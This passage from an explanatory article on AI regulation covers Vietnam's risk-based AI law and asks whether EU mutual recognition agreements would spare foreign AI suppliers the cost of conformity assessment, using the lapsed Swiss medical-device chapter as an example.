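Vietnam has moved closest to the EU's model by choice. Its AI law, passed in December 2025 and in force since March 2026, sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, and some foreign suppliers must have a representative or a commercial presence in the country. South Korea also requires this of larger foreign firms. Later decrees must supply much of the detail. Vietnam has made slow progress on its chemicals inventory, which is a reason to wait for enforcement before calling the AI law a full copy of the EU's. Complying with the law gives a Vietnamese firm no formal advantage in Europe, where it must still go through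 the AI Act's own procedure.

### What a mutual recognition agreement would save

Under a mutual recognition agreement, two markets accept each other's product assessments. The EU has such agreements with a handful of countries, including Switzerland, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, for sectors such as machinery and telecoms equipment. Usually, this means an approved laboratory in Auckland, for example, can test a product against European rules and issue a certificate that is valid in Europe. The manufacturer must still meet those rules but avoids the expense and delay of using a European laboratory. In many sectors, the EU and Switzerland also treat their rules as equivalent, so one assessment serves both markets.

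None of these agreements has a chapter on AI. The AI Act allows for the usual kind, since a testing body in a country that has an agreement with the EU may be authorised to assess high-risk systems. But most suppliers of high-risk software assess their own products, so they have no outside certificate to be recognised. The Penang firm that makes CV-sorting software would therefore save nothing on testing. It would gain only from the Swiss kind, under which its compliance with a Malaysian law would count in Europe. That would require Malaysia to have an equivalent law and the EU to accept it as equivalent.

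Makers of physical products have more at stake. Suppose a Swiss company makes a scanner with built-in AI, and an outside assessment costs 60,000 euros in each market (again an invented figure). With recognition, the company saves 60,000 euros and no longer needs a representative in the EU. It has to collect data and write documentation once, with or without recognition.

Swiss medical technology companies have already lost this benefit. In May 2021 new EU rules on medical devices took effect, and the EU declined to update that chapter of the agreement while talks on its wider relationship with Switzerland were failing. Although Switzerland had aligned its law with the new rules, its manufacturers immediately became foreign suppliers and had to appoint representatives in the EU.
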